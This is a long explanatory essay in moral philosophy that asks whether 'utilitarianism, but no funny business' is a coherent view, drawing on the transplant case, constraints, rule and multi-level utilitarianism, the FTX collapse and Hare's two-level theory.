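# Does "utilitarianism, but no funny business" name a coherent ethical system?

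## What does someone mean by "utilitarianism, but no funny business"?

Utilitarianism is the moral view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, counting everyone equally. "Utilitarianism, but no funny business" describes the stance of many people who want to do as much good as possible but will not lie, steal or kill to do it, and who distrust any argument that reaches a bizarre conclusion. Philosophers have worked for two centuries to make "utilitarianism" precise, but "no funny business" is usually explained with a few examples and no definition. Critics object that without a definition, the phrase fits many incompatible moralities.

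Some people hold this stance under other names. *What Deontological Bars?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes "constraint consequentialists", who try to improve the world without breaking hard-and-fast rules. For instance, they would not assassinate an elected leader, even one whose bad policies will kill thousands. The essay treats the ban on killing as the easy case and tries to identify the other rules. In *Less Utilitarian Than Thou*, on the same blog, a writer who accepts the label "utilitarian" reports being less willing than most people to do bad things for the greater good. The writer opposes or doubts officials who shade the truth to prevent a panic, protests that block traffic, and bans on misinformation, all of which many non-utilitarians accept.

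### The parts of utilitarianism

*Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook whose authors include the philosopher Richard Chappell, divides utilitarianism into four parts. The first is consequentialism, the claim that an act's rightness depends only on how good its results are. Breaking a promise is then usually wrong, but only because it usually does harm, and it is right if it is the only way to save a life. Welfarism adds that results are good or bad only because of how they affect the well-being of individuals. Impartiality means that a given amount of well-being has the same value whoever enjoys it, whether a stranger or one's own child. Aggregationism means that well-being adds up across people, so that improving five lives by some amount is five times as good as improving one life by that amount.

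Consequentialism is much broader than utilitarianism. A consequentialist who thinks that beauty or equality matters in addition to well-being, or that benefits to the worst-off should count for more, is not a utilitarian.

Nobody can foresee every result, so many utilitarians multiply the value of each possible result by its probability and add up the products. By this method, a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives (0.10 × 1,000 = 100 expected lives) is better than a 50% chance of saving 150 (0.50 × 150 = 75).

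The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides the classic utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick into eleven claims. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a theorist can consistently keep some and drop others, and many have. Wanting utilitarianism with something taken out is therefore ordinary in moral philosophy, but the theorists who do this name the claim they are giving up.

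### The surgeon

The case that best explains why people want a restriction began as a passing example in Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967). Foot imagined a scarce drug that could save either one patient who needs all of it or five others who need a fifth each. We would give it to the five. She asked why we do not also feel justified in killing someone for "spare parts" to graft onto people who need them.

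Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, added detail to the story. A surgeon whose transplants never fail has five patients who will die today without new organs. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A young man in excellent health, with the right blood type, comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks for his organs, and the young man sympathises but declines. Everyone Thomson asked said it would not be permissible for the surgeon to operate anyway.

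A utilitarian compares the outcomes, and if the surgeon operates, one person dies instead of five. In a real hospital, the comparison would also have to include other effects, such as what happens once patients learn that a check-up can kill them. So the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry stipulates that the source of the organs stays secret, the recipients recover, nobody catches the doctor, and the doctor knows all this with high probability. Utilitarianism then seems to imply that the operation is permissible and, worse, obligatory. Some utilitarians accept this conclusion because they think our intuitions evolved for normal situations and are no guide to one this strange. Most people find it abominable and want a morality that still counts lives but forbids killing the young man.

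They accept some trades of one life for five, so they cannot simply want to ban them all. They accept Foot's division of the drug, and they accept that the driver of a runaway trolley may steer away from five workmen onto a side track where he will kill one. Thomson's respondents were as unanimous about the driver as about the surgeon. The restriction therefore needs a principle that forbids the surgeon's act but permits the driver's.

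Foot proposed that the duty not to injure people is generally stricter than the duty to help them. The driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few as he can, whereas the surgeon would be injuring one person to help five. Thomson replied with the case of a bystander at the switch, who kills one man if he throws it and lets five die if he does nothing. Thomson thought he may throw it, but Foot's idea, which Thomson put as a flat rule that killing one is worse than letting five die, would forbid him. Both philosophers condemn the surgeon, but that agreement did not give them a shared rule for the bystander, and someone who says only "not that" about the surgeon has even less basis for deciding the next case.

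### Constraints

What most people seem to want in the surgeon's case is a constraint, meaning a moral rule against a kind of act that holds even when the act would have better results. Recent debates about AI safety use the term "deontological bar" for a constraint that good results may not override. (Deontology is the family of moral theories built on duties and rules, such as "do not lie", that do not depend on results alone.)

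A constraint differs from a strong dislike of what it forbids, though the two are easy to confuse. Someone who thinks one killing is worse than five deaths from organ failure can condemn the surgeon and remain a consequentialist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry then changes the case so that the five patients are dying because someone tried to murder them. Operating would now result in one killing instead of five, so a person who merely counts killings as very bad results should tell the surgeon to operate. Most people still say he must not. Thomson also imagined a surgeon who poisoned the five himself for an inheritance and now repents. If he does nothing, he will have murdered five people, but she held that he still may not cut up the young man. The rule here is "do not kill him", which differs from "keep killings to a minimum" and even from "keep your own killings to a minimum".

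The same gap appears with lying. A consequentialist who calls lying wrong may mean that false beliefs are a bad result. If so, *Deontology for Consequentialists* points out, the consequentialist ought to lie to a listener who will believe the opposite of whatever they hear. A deontologist who thinks people have a right to the truth may refuse to lie even then.

Combining utilitarian aims with a few non-utilitarian principles is an old idea, and utilitarians have treated it with some respect. In *Utilitarianism for and against* (Smart and Williams, 1973), Smart defended utilitarianism and harshly criticised ethical systems that put obeying a rule above preventing misery. But he granted that it is harder to argue persuasively against a "restrained deontology" that adds principles of justice and fair distribution to the utilitarian principle.

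### What makes an act right, and how to decide

Two people can both say they would maximise well-being but never kill a patient, and mean different things. One may be giving a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, and the other a decision procedure, which is the method a person should use to decide what to do.

Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick all denied that utilitarians must calculate the consequences of everything they do, though critics have often supposed so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry draws analogies with a golfer, whose ball obeys the laws of physics although he calculates no forces before he swings, and an investor, who judges success by total return but may do best by buying an index fund and leaving it alone. Similarly, total well-being could determine which acts are right even if people who tried to calculate it at every turn would do badly. *Types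 of Utilitarianism* says that constant calculation has no known defender. Utilitarians generally advise people to follow familiar rules, such as those against lying, stealing and killing, because those rules usually lead to better results than fresh estimates do. The chapter calls this position multi-level utilitarianism.

For a multi-level utilitarian, "no funny business" can simply be advice about how to make decisions. Hospitals should want surgeons who never even think of killing a patient for organs, because a surgeon who weighed the option each time would sometimes miscalculate and commit murder. But in the stipulated case the calculation is correct, so the multi-level utilitarian has to admit that operating would be the right act, even if a good surgeon would never do it. Someone who builds the constraint into the criterion of rightness says that the operation is wrong even with every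 stipulation in place. In actual hospitals, the two might behave identically for their whole careers.

Rule utilitarians instead hold that an act is right if it conforms to the rules whose general acceptance would produce the most well-being. They can condemn the surgeon even if they grant that his operation would save four lives on balance, as long as those rules forbid it.

People's behavior does not always reveal which of these they believe. Econlib's *Governing Least*, a post on the philosopher Dan Moller's book of the same name, cites his observation that utilitarians often urge self-sacrifice but rarely urge sacrificing others, although their principles seem to call for both. They may be reluctant because they hold a constraint they haven't stated, or because they recognize that schemes for sacrificing other people tend to turn out badly.

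### Forbidden means and unwelcome conclusions

So far, "funny business" has referred to means such as lying, theft and killing. People also use phrases like this about conclusions they find absurd, even when acting on them requires none of those means. Imagine a choice between saving one person's life and sparing a large number of other people a mild headache. *Types of Utilitarianism* accepts that for some number of headaches, perhaps extremely large, preventing the headaches is better. It adds that societies already make trades like this when they let cars go fast enough to kill some people for the convenience of the rest.

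Another such conclusion concerns population size. Suppose free contraceptives would prevent overcrowding and hunger, but without them so many extra people would be born, each with a life worth living, that total well-being would be higher. A utilitarian who counts the total seems obliged to oppose the contraceptives, a conclusion many utilitarians themselves find implausible. Those who think well-being consists only of pleasure face a further problem: Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its users a lifetime of delightful illusions. If pleasure were all that mattered, it would seem irrational to refuse to plug in.

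A constraint against killing doesn't change any of these verdicts. To avoid them, a utilitarian has to change how well-being adds up or what it consists of. Those changes may not help with the surgeon's case. For example, deciding that no number of headaches outweighs a life leaves open whether five lives outweigh one. The surgeon's case involves both a forbidden means and an appalling conclusion, so a person's horror at it doesn't show whether "no funny business" is meant to rule out such means or such conclusions.

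Paying people to donate organs shows the difference between the two meanings. *Less Utilitarian Than Thou* favours it as a remedy for the organ shortage and mentions that other people object. The donors are willing, and nobody has to deceive or rob them. Someone who rules out only lying, theft and killing therefore has no reason to object, but someone who wants to avoid unsettling conclusions may well object.

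### Three meanings of "coherent"

Whether the stance is coherent depends on which fault "coherent" is supposed to rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) mentions several things philosophers expect of a moral theory, including that its principles should be consistent, that its parts should fit together, that it should explain its verdicts as well as list them, and that people should be able to apply it. One can draw three separate tests from these, and a view can pass one and fail another.

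The weakest sense of coherence is freedom from contradiction. Taken literally, the phrase fails even this test, because the surgeon can't follow both "always do what produces the most well-being" and "never kill a patient." Saying that the restriction wins whenever the two conflict removes the contradiction, and that is probably what most people mean by "but."

A view is determinate if it gives a definite verdict in the cases it is meant to cover. "Produce the most well-being, but never kill, steal or do anything else of that kind" is consistent but not determinate, because nobody has said what else is of that kind. Heathwood (2007), in *Book Notes* in the journal *Ethics*, made a similar complaint about Mark Timmons's textbook, which defends a theory with several basic duties and no higher principle to rank them when they conflict. Heathwood was sympathetic to theories with many duties,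 but he thought this one failed to the extent that it gave no verdict, because it left people, including bigots and zealots, to intuit the answer for themselves. He distinguished this from the familiar problem that utilitarians have trouble knowing what the results of an act will be. A utilitarian who cannot predict the results still knows which facts would settle the question, whereas on Timmons's theory there are no such facts in the unranked cases.

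The strictest test is whether a single rationale unifies the view. "Produce the most well-being, but never take an organ without consent" is consistent, and it gives the surgeon a clear answer. But it looks like a patch, because it doesn't explain why organs are special, or why consent should override well-being here if well-being is the point of morality everywhere else. Philosophers often mean this kind of misfit when they call a theory incoherent. The standard "incoherence objection" to rule consequentialism, the wider family to which rule utilitarianism belongs, is that it is inconsistent for someone who cares above all about good results to obey a rule when breaking it would do more good. Brad Hooker, a leading rule consequentialist whom *Types of Utilitarianism* quotes, replies that the case for his theory need not start from that overriding concern. It can instead be that the theory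 succeeds in impartially justifying moral rules that people already find plausible.

Unrestricted utilitarianism does well on all three tests, yet it still seems to imply that the surgeon should kill his patient. Being coherent in these senses therefore doesn't make a theory right. Some philosophers also reject the third test. Pluralists such as W. D. Ross don't expect a single rationale to lie behind all our basic duties. Ross held that there are several such duties and that the right act is the one that best respects them in the circumstances.

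## How much is left open when the restriction is not spelled out?

Someone who follows "utilitarianism, but no funny business" first rules out the options that count as funny business, then picks whichever remaining option does the most good. The word "utilitarianism" covers the second step, but the first requires a list of forbidden acts, which the phrase doesn't include.

Critics argue that many different lists of what counts as "funny business" fit the phrase equally well, so where those lists lead to different choices, a person cannot work out what to do from the phrase alone.

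Such cases may be rare. If the option that does the most good is also innocent, as giving to an effective charity usually is, everyone who accepts the phrase can choose it, whatever sensible list of forbidden acts they have in mind. The restriction changes a decision only when a suspect act would do more good than any innocent one, but that is when a person most needs to know whether the act is forbidden.

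### A charity director with four options

Suppose the director of a charity can carry out only one of four plans. An honest fundraising campaign would save 10 lives, a campaign that misleads donors would save 14, stealing money would save 40, and killing one person would save 1,000. These figures already account for the victim's death and every side effect, such as the damage to the charity if someone finds out. The director's choice then depends entirely on what the restriction forbids.

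| What the restriction forbids | Best remaining plan | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Killing | 1,000 |
| Killing | Theft | 40 |
| Killing and theft | Misleading donors | 14 |
| Killing, theft and misleading donors | Honest fundraising | 10 |
| All three, unless the gain over honesty exceeds 500 lives (killing), 50 (theft) or 5 (misleading) | Killing | 1,000 |
| The same, but with 1,000 lives as the limit for killing | Honest fundraising | 10 |

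If we leave aside the limits in the last two rows, there are eight possible lists, because each of the three suspect acts can be either permitted or forbidden. Four lists permit killing, and on all four the director should kill. Hardly anyone who says "no funny business" would accept those lists. On the other four, the director should steal on two, mislead donors on one and be honest on one.

The last two rows add thresholds, the amounts of good above which a constraint no longer applies. Misleading donors would save 4 more lives than honesty and theft would save 30 more. These are within their limits of 5 and 50, so both bans hold. Killing would save 990 more, which is over its limit of 500, so the director is required to kill but still forbidden to mislead a donor. If the limit for killing is 1,000 instead, that ban holds too and she should run the honest campaign. Two people could agree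 on which acts are forbidden, and that the bans give way in an emergency, without noticing that they disagree about whether she should kill someone.

The question about donors has a real counterpart in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and use the most effective ways of helping others. Karnofsky (2022), in *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, asked whether utilitarianism favours honest communication or saying "whatever it takes" to get people to donate to the best charities. He thought the answer was unclear at best, and that people had very different views of it.

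### What a completion has to settle

A completion, meaning a full statement of what the restriction forbids, when it applies, and how much must be at stake before it gives way, needs more than a list of forbidden acts and some thresholds. Even naming the kinds of act is difficult. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in November 2022 after using customers' money to prop up a hedge fund owned by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who was also a major donor to effective altruism. *Deontology is not the solution*, a post written in the aftermath, considers three rules that might have stopped him. A rule against murder would not have applied. "Do not misuse customer funds" comes closer, but people who want the money can persuade themselves that they aren't misusing it. A rule against propping up an insolvent hedge fund with customers' money in the hope of winning it back would have fitted the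 case exactly, but only someone who already knew what had happened could have written it.

Anyone spelling out the restriction also has to decide whether intentions matter. Some moral theories are stricter about harming a person as a means to an end than about causing harm as a foreseen side effect. *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (Chappell 2023) calls the first kind "instrumental harm". Suppose two fundraisers send out the same true but easily misread sentence. One hopes that donors will misread it, and the other merely knows that some will. A ban on intentional deception applies only to the first, while a ban on knowingly causing false beliefs applies to both.

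Foot relied on the difference between doing harm and allowing it to condemn the surgeon. Unruh (2023) observes in *The constraint against doing harm and long-term consequences* that many people think doing harm is harder to justify. But anyone who relies on this difference has to say which harms a person counts as doing. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argued in 2021 that everyday acts have so many indirect effects on people in the far future that a constraint against doing harm implies we should do as little as possible. A usable completion would have to avoid that result, perhaps by leaving out harms that nobody could foresee.

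Risk raises a similar problem. *The train to crazy town*, a 2022 post about how far people will follow utilitarian reasoning, describes a gamble from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. Pressing a button has a 51% chance of doubling all the well-being in existence and a 49% chance of destroying the world. Each press raises expected well-being by 2% (0.51 × 2 = 1.02), so a person who maximises expected well-being should keep pressing. After ten presses, the chance that the world still exists is about 0.1%. A ban on killing presumably covers a 49% chance of killing everyone, but it can't cover every tiny chance of killing someone, or it would forbid driving to work. A ban on theft needs a similar limit, because a person may take money fully expecting to return it.

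Finally, an unstated restriction leaves open who judges whether an act is on the list and whether the stakes justify an exception. A commenter on *Deontology is not the solution* thought that this was the real problem at FTX. If the company gambled with customers' money for the greater good, it judged badly, but it also made a decision that nobody had entrusted to it. The commenter contrasted FTX with elected officials, whose job includes making hard trade-offs for other people.

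The collapse also started an argument about what effective altruism forbade. The Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* quotes MacAskill, one of the movement's leaders, as saying that it had emphasised "the respect of common-sense moral constraints" for years. He added that if those involved had committed fraud, they had entirely abandoned the movement's principles. The pseudonymous Violet Hour (2022), in *FTX, 'EA Principles', and 'The (Longtermist) EA Community'*, replied that those principles were too vague to support the accusation.

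Violet Hour compares this to the case of a child in Victorian England whose family motto is "act with virtue". The child supports votes for women. The father says this disgraces the family's principles, and every living relative agrees. The child answers that treating people equally is a virtue. Violet Hour thinks the motto is too vague to say who is right. The relatives' agreement doesn't show that the child broke it, because they are only now deciding what it means. Violet Hour thinks "common-sense morality" doesn't settle much either. A vegan who refuses to eat the turkey at the family's Christmas dinner may be violating it, but that is a poor reason for the vegan to eat the turkey.

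Fraud is an awkward example for this argument, since almost everyone would count it as funny business. Violet Hour acknowledges that prominent effective altruists had recommended honesty and integrity long before FTX failed. But their statements left it less clear whether very large benefits could excuse a fraud. Many effective altruists were consequentialists, others accepted constraints that weaken as the stakes rise, and Bankman-Fried had enough money to believe that his own case was exceptional. He may also never have accepted the restriction. He later described his talk about ethics as "mostly a front", and Daily Nous' *FTX, Moral Philosophy, Public Philosophy* (2022) reports Eden Lin's suggestion that he meant the rule against breaking common-sense prohibitions for the greater good.

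### Hoel's charge of dilution

A few months before FTX collapsed, the neuroscientist and essayist Erik Hoel argued that effective altruism was acceptable only because of rules that came from outside its core. *Why I am not an effective altruist* (Hoel, 2022) begins with cases where utilitarian reasoning seems plainly right, such as the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a passer-by who should rescue a child drowning in a shallow pond, even if it means getting their clothes muddy. Hoel thinks this reasoning resembles Newtonian physics, which works well for cannonballs but fails for galaxies, and that people who apply it more widely end up approving of a surgeon who hunts strangers at night for their organs.

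Hoel calls such conclusions the "poison" in utilitarianism and says that utilitarians must either swallow it or dilute it by adding rules that have nothing to do with maximising the good, much as Ptolemy added small circles to the planets' orbits to make an Earth-centred model fit the sky. Hoel believes that effective altruists have added such rules. He thinks they could not otherwise explain what is wrong with a boss who makes his workers miserable and gives his income to charity, or with assassinating a stingy billionaire to frighten the others into giving.

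Hoel doubts that the added rules are clear enough to work. When effective altruists say that they never cause harm, he asks whether inaction doesn't also cause harm by their own definition. When they say that they reject fanaticism, he asks, "where does it begin and end?" In both cases, he is asking them to spell out the rule. He still prefers diluting the poison to swallowing it, and he advises the movement to keep diluting it until nobody can object to what is left. By then, he thinks, the movement's principles will say little more than that people should make the world better.

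Hoel is right that an absolute ban on killing doesn't follow from the claim that only well-being matters, but a rule can be definite even if it comes from outside a theory. If the charity director may never kill, steal or mislead, she knows what to do. Her view also has content, because it still requires her to choose an honest campaign that saves 10 lives over an honest one that saves 3, and plenty of donors don't choose charities that way. Hoel's comparison with Ptolemy works better against a person who adds a new rule each time they meet a conclusion they dislike, because that person can't work out what to do in the next case from a record of past reactions.

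*The train to crazy town* presents a more formal version of the worry, based on a 1996 article by the economist Tyler Cowen. It compares two options, A and B, where A is better in every respect except perhaps total well-being, and then keeps adding well-being to B. Either B eventually overtakes A, however terrible B is in other ways, or further additions come to count for almost nothing. Effective altruists want large numbers to keep mattering, so the post concludes that they have no principled way to stop the numbers from outweighing everything else.

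This dilemma assumes that every consideration goes onto a single scale. An absolute ban instead removes an option before the weighing starts. The director can count every extra life when she compares honest campaigns, but no number of lives makes killing an option. The dilemma is therefore a problem for completions that weigh constraints against benefits. Absolute constraints have a different drawback, since they forbid a killing no matter how many people will die without it.

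The post's own solution is to give up the idea that we can always rank one option against another, and to rely on judgment when we can't. Borrowing a point from the philosopher Bernard Williams, it argues that insisting on a line is principled even though there may be no principled place to draw it. People may be able to live well that way, but they will not have a determinate view, since two people of good judgment could put the director's theft on different sides of the line.

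### Chappell's deliberately partial view

The philosopher Richard Chappell considers the incompleteness an advantage. In *Beneficentrism* (2022), he coined that word for the view that promoting the general welfare is "deeply important" and should be one of a person's central projects. He also calls it "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". The parts he leaves out include the rejection of constraints and the demand that people always do as much good as they can. Utilitarians think beneficentrism covers all of fundamental morality. Others can combine it with constraints, special duties to their families or permission to favour themselves.

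Effective altruists sometimes make the related defence that their project is practical and was never meant to be a moral theory. Sebo (2024), in *Esoteric Altruism*, notes that this protects the project from some objections to utilitarianism, such as that it demands too much, but may leave it more exposed to others. A moral theory might be true even if nobody should accept it in practice, but being unfit for acceptance would be a more serious fault in a practical project.

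Beneficentrism has definite implications even without a list of forbidden acts. An Oxfam chief executive once argued that the charity should not work only in countries where schooling is cheap, because that would abandon children in places like South Sudan. Chappell imagines that the same money could educate either 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh. Choosing South Sudan would leave 900 more children without schooling, so he thinks that choice would abandon more children. Neither choice requires lying or stealing, so a beneficentrist can decide between them without a theory of constraints.

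Chappell takes the same approach in *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, where he supports a principle proposed by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill. When a great deal of good is at stake, the principle requires people to choose an option close to the best, provided that "no serious side-constraints" apply and their own legitimate interests are comparatively minor. Unruh had called this "constrained utilitarianism" and argued for a more limited duty that leaves people latitude in whom they help. Chappell replies that nobody has latitude to let a person drown when pressing a button would send a robot lifeguard without requiring any sacrifice. He points out that his argument doesn't depend on any particular view of constraints, so people can accept the principle whether they think constraints always hold or sometimes give way.

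That is a good answer to anyone who thinks an unfinished view must be useless. But it doesn't help the charity director decide whether to mislead her donors. The principle applies to that choice only if no serious side-constraint forbids misleading them, and whether one does is what she wanted to know. Beneficentrism also commits its followers to less than the phrase does, because a beneficentrist can reject every constraint, as a strict utilitarian does. Someone who says "but no funny business" claims that certain acts are off limits, and it is fair to ask which ones.

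### Do other theories have the same problem?

A defender of the phrase might reply that every moral theory contains vague terms. A deontologist who forbids lying still has to decide about half-truths, and utilitarians disagree about what well-being is. Karnofsky believes effective altruists are trying to maximise something they can neither define nor measure. Some of them think the more people there are in the long-run future, the better, while others think nearly the opposite. Two sincere followers of plain utilitarianism could therefore work against each other.

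*Near Utilitarian Alternatives*, a chapter from the same textbook as *Types of Utilitarianism*, identifies a similar gap in partialism, the view that we may give extra weight to ourselves and the people close to us. Partialists don't agree on how much extra weight is justified, and any exact figure seems arbitrary.

These comparisons show that it would be unfair to reject the phrase merely for being vague. But they don't make it any clearer, and anyone who adopts it takes on the disagreements about well-being as well as those about funny business. People who disagree about well-being at least agree on the question, which is what makes a life go well for the person living it, and they can test their answers against cases. People who disagree about funny business start with a few examples and no agreed question. They could ask whether an act uses someone as a mere means, or whether things would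 go badly if everyone felt free to do it, but by choosing one they would already have begun to write a completion.

### Do the different versions agree in ordinary life?

Another reply is that the missing details seldom matter. According to *Near Utilitarian Alternatives*, adding constraints to a theory like utilitarianism makes little practical difference, because the most effective ways to improve the world don't involve violating anyone's rights. Multi-level utilitarians respect those rights in practice anyway.

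The charity director's case shows that this reply depends on the numbers. Suppose that donors usually discover when a charity has misled them, so that the misleading campaign would save only 8 lives, and that theft and killing would backfire and save none. The honest campaign would then be best on every list, including the empty one. For someone deciding which malaria charity to support, the real numbers probably look like this. Karnofsky's description of most effective altruists also supports the reply. He says they take jobs at organisations that use socially accepted methods, donate unusually large amounts, perhaps stop eating meat, and otherwise behave much as they would have anyway. But he attributes their restraint to good judgment and moderation, and thinks that the movement's ideas don't offer enough guidance to produce it.

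The agreement is less reliable for people with power. *Deontology is not the solution* argues that everyday moral rules work well because people can predict the situations in which they will need them. A surgeon, for example, knows in advance that patients will arrive with healthy organs. Someone who runs a government or a huge company faces unfamiliar choices with very high stakes, and some of these call for compromises that would be unacceptable in private life. This makes it hard to know beforehand which constraints to adopt.

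The reply also works only if "no funny business" refers to forbidden means. Some people may instead use the phrase to avoid unwelcome conclusions, like the one about headaches, by denying that small benefits to many people add up. *Near Utilitarian Alternatives* warns that theories of this kind differ sharply from utilitarianism in practice, since many real decisions set the large interests of a few people against the small interests of many. Someone who restricts utilitarianism this way could disagree about an ordinary speed limit with others who accept "utilitarianism, but no funny business".

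Even a minority's disagreement can be serious in a group whose members have to trust one another. Karnofsky imagines that 80% of the utilitarians in effective altruism think their theory supports honesty and integrity, while 20% think it doesn't. He expects that this would make the community unusually dishonest. High-integrity behaviour works better where it is common, so the conduct of the 20% might also weaken the case for integrity for everyone else.

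## Does utilitarianism already forbid funny business when it is applied with care?

Many utilitarians think "but no funny business" is redundant. Fraud, theft and violence usually turn out badly, so a careful utilitarian will avoid them without an extra rule.

The reading depends on a distinction between naive and prudent utilitarians. A naive utilitarian acts on their own estimate of the results in each case. A prudent utilitarian has the same goal but knows that such estimates often mislead, and so follows trusted rules even when an estimate favours breaking one. Effective altruists sometimes define "naive" differently. *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism*, an entry on the movement's main online forum, uses the word for people who overlook indirect and delayed effects. A surgeon who counts the damage to public trust in hospitals isn't naive in that sense, but he is still naive in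 the first sense if he relies on his own estimate of that damage to decide whether a patient lives.

### Mill's almanac

John Stuart Mill defended moral rules in *What Utilitarianism Is*, the second chapter of his *Utilitarianism* (1861). Critics had complained that nobody has time to work out how an act will affect the general happiness before doing it. Mill answered that humanity has had its entire history to work this out. A man tempted to rob or kill someone doesn't have to consider for the first time whether theft and murder make people unhappy. Mill compared moral rules to the Nautical Almanac, a book of astronomical tables that sailors took to sea because they couldn't do the calculations on board. He thought that rules such as honesty could be based on happiness in the same way that navigation is based on astronomy.

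Mill used this approach to explain what is wrong with a convenient lie. The lie may get someone out of a momentary embarrassment, but it also weakens the liar's own feeling for the truth and other people's ability to rely on what they hear. He thought civilisation depends on that reliance more than on almost anything else, so he counted most convenient lies as harmful. He allowed exceptions, mainly for denying a fact to keep information from a criminal, or bad news from someone dangerously ill, when this would save a person from great and undeserved harm. He wanted people to acknowledge such exceptions and, if possible, define their limits, so that they wouldn't spread unnecessarily.

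Mill therefore had a method for deciding which acts to forbid, which the phrase "no funny business" does not provide. For each kind of act, he would ask what experience has taught about its effects and in what circumstances those effects change.

### Hare's archangel and prole

The British philosopher R. M. Hare developed the idea into a theory with two levels of moral thinking. In *Moral Conflicts* (1978), he wrote that people at the "intuitive" level apply simple principles they learned growing up, such as "do not lie". At the "critical" level, they put their intuitions aside and look for a judgment they could accept whichever person's place they occupied. Hare argued that this leads to the same judgments a utilitarian would make by comparing the results of each act. People also use critical thinking to choose the simple principles and to decide between them when they conflict.

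Hare imagined two beings who each use only one level of moral thinking. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, so he can work out every case on the spot and needs no principles. The "prole", named after the lower class in George Orwell's *1984*, can't think critically and has to get his principles from other people. Everyone is partly like both. Hare thought philosophy couldn't determine when a person should think like an archangel, because that depends on the person's powers of thought and character.

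Hare thought that most people should rarely do the utilitarian calculation themselves, because they are often short of time and tend to "cook" it in their own favour. They can easily persuade themselves that a lie that gets them out of trouble does a lot of good and little harm to anyone else. Hare wanted moral principles to be strong enough to resist this, so he objected to calling them "rules of thumb". An engineer can ignore a rule of thumb without a qualm, but a well-brought-up person who breaks a moral principle feels guilty, even when breaking it is right. Hare imagined smuggling a young woman, Fräulein Schmidt, out of East Berlin in his luggage to save her from a brutal interrogation. He was quite sure that he ought to lie if the guards asked what was in the trunk. He would still feel guilty about lying, and he believed that he would be a morally worse man if he felt no guilt.

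Hare chose moral principles by how well they work across the cases people actually meet. He compared this to wearing a seat belt. Suppose seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in the other 5%, perhaps because a driver would otherwise have been thrown clear of a burning car. It is still rational to wear one. Hare thought that philosophers who reject a moral principle because it fails in some bizarre case make the same mistake as a driver who refuses to wear a seat belt because it might trap him in a burning car.

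The seat belt comparison is incomplete, because a driver has to put the belt on before knowing what kind of crash is coming, if any, while someone thinking of telling a lie already knows a good deal about the situation. Hare's percentages therefore support a rule against lying only if people are bad at recognising the exceptions when they meet them.

### Why a good argument for breaking a rule may be a bad sign

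Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, gave a reason to think people are bad at this. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), he suggested that humans evolved to seek power while sincerely believing they would use it better than the current rulers, and then to use it for themselves. He described humans as running on "corrupted hardware", meaning the brain. If he is right, a would-be revolutionary's feeling that his rule would benefit everyone is poor evidence that it would.

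Yudkowsky's remedy is a rule that people who care about their tribe should not cheat their way into power, even when the tribe really would gain from it. The rule sounds absurd, but he thought it might be wiser than one about cases where the tribe only *seems* to gain, because people would answer that in their case the gain is real. He regarded the rule as ordinary consequentialism applied to ways of thinking instead of single acts.

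Jan Kulveit, a researcher active in effective altruism, argued in *Deontology and virtue ethics as "effective theories" of consequentialist ethics* (2022) that limited knowledge gives people reason enough to follow rules. In physics, an "effective theory" is a simplified theory that predicts well enough where the full one is too hard to use. Someone calculating a gun's aim on a pocket calculator should use Newton's mechanics rather than quantum mechanics, even though quantum mechanics is the deeper theory. Kulveit thinks moral rules relate to consequentialism in a similar way. The results of following a rule thousands of times are easier to predict and check than the results of one act. An act also shapes the character behind a person's later decisions, and Kulveit believes this effect is often larger than the act's effect on the outside world.

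Kulveit concludes that a person with a clever consequentialist argument for breaking a sensible rule is probably more confused than they think. After some alarming news about AI in 2022, for instance, a few people proposed extreme measures of the kind that would include sabotaging other people's work. He thinks these plans looked like clearly bad bets once people considered how others would respond, and that anyone who simply followed their moral intuitions would have reached the same answer sooner.

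### How reliable does a person have to be?

An invented example shows how much this argument can prove. Suppose that only 1 in 100 tempting breaches of some rule would do more good than harm. A fairly perceptive person recognises 90% of the beneficial breaches but mistakenly approves 10% of the harmful ones. Out of 10,000 tempting breaches, the person approves 90 of the 100 beneficial ones and 990 of the 9,900 harmful ones, so only about 8% of the breaches they approve (90 out of 1,080) are beneficial.

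If each beneficial breach gains 100 units of well-being and each harmful one loses 50, the average result of an approved breach is (90 × 100 − 990 × 50) ÷ 1,080 = −37.5 units. This person would do better never to break the rule, even though they would miss 90 chances to do good. They judge nine out of ten cases of each kind correctly, but harmful temptations are so much more common that most of the breaches they approve are harmful.

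The result changes if we alter one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Beneficial breaches approved | Harmful breaches approved | Share beneficial | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 | 990 | 8% | −37.5 |
| Person wrongly approves only 0.1% of harmful breaches | 90 | 9.9 | 90% | +85 |
| 1 in 10 tempting breaches is beneficial | 900 | 900 | 50% | +25 |
| A beneficial breach gains 1,000 units | 90 | 990 | 8% | +37.5 |

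In the second row, the person is so reliable that holding them to the rule does harm. This would be true even if they were somewhat less reliable. With the other figures unchanged, breaking the rule does more good than harm once the person wrongly approves fewer than about 1.8% of the harmful breaches.

The third row may describe small, kind lies, a tenth of which could easily be harmless or better, but it surely doesn't describe murder. A prudent utilitarian therefore has a reason, rather than just an arbitrary list, for being stricter about some acts than others.

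The last row is more worrying because the person's judgment is as poor as it was originally, but the possible gain is now large enough to make the breach worth the risk. The rule in effect has a threshold, here a gain of 550 units. A defender can reply that bold plans usually also risk more. If the harmful breaches lose 500 units instead of 50, the average falls to −375. People who believe they are about to do enormous good may also be wrong more often than people with modest plans. Both replies seem right about coups and large frauds, but they depend on facts that might differ in another case.

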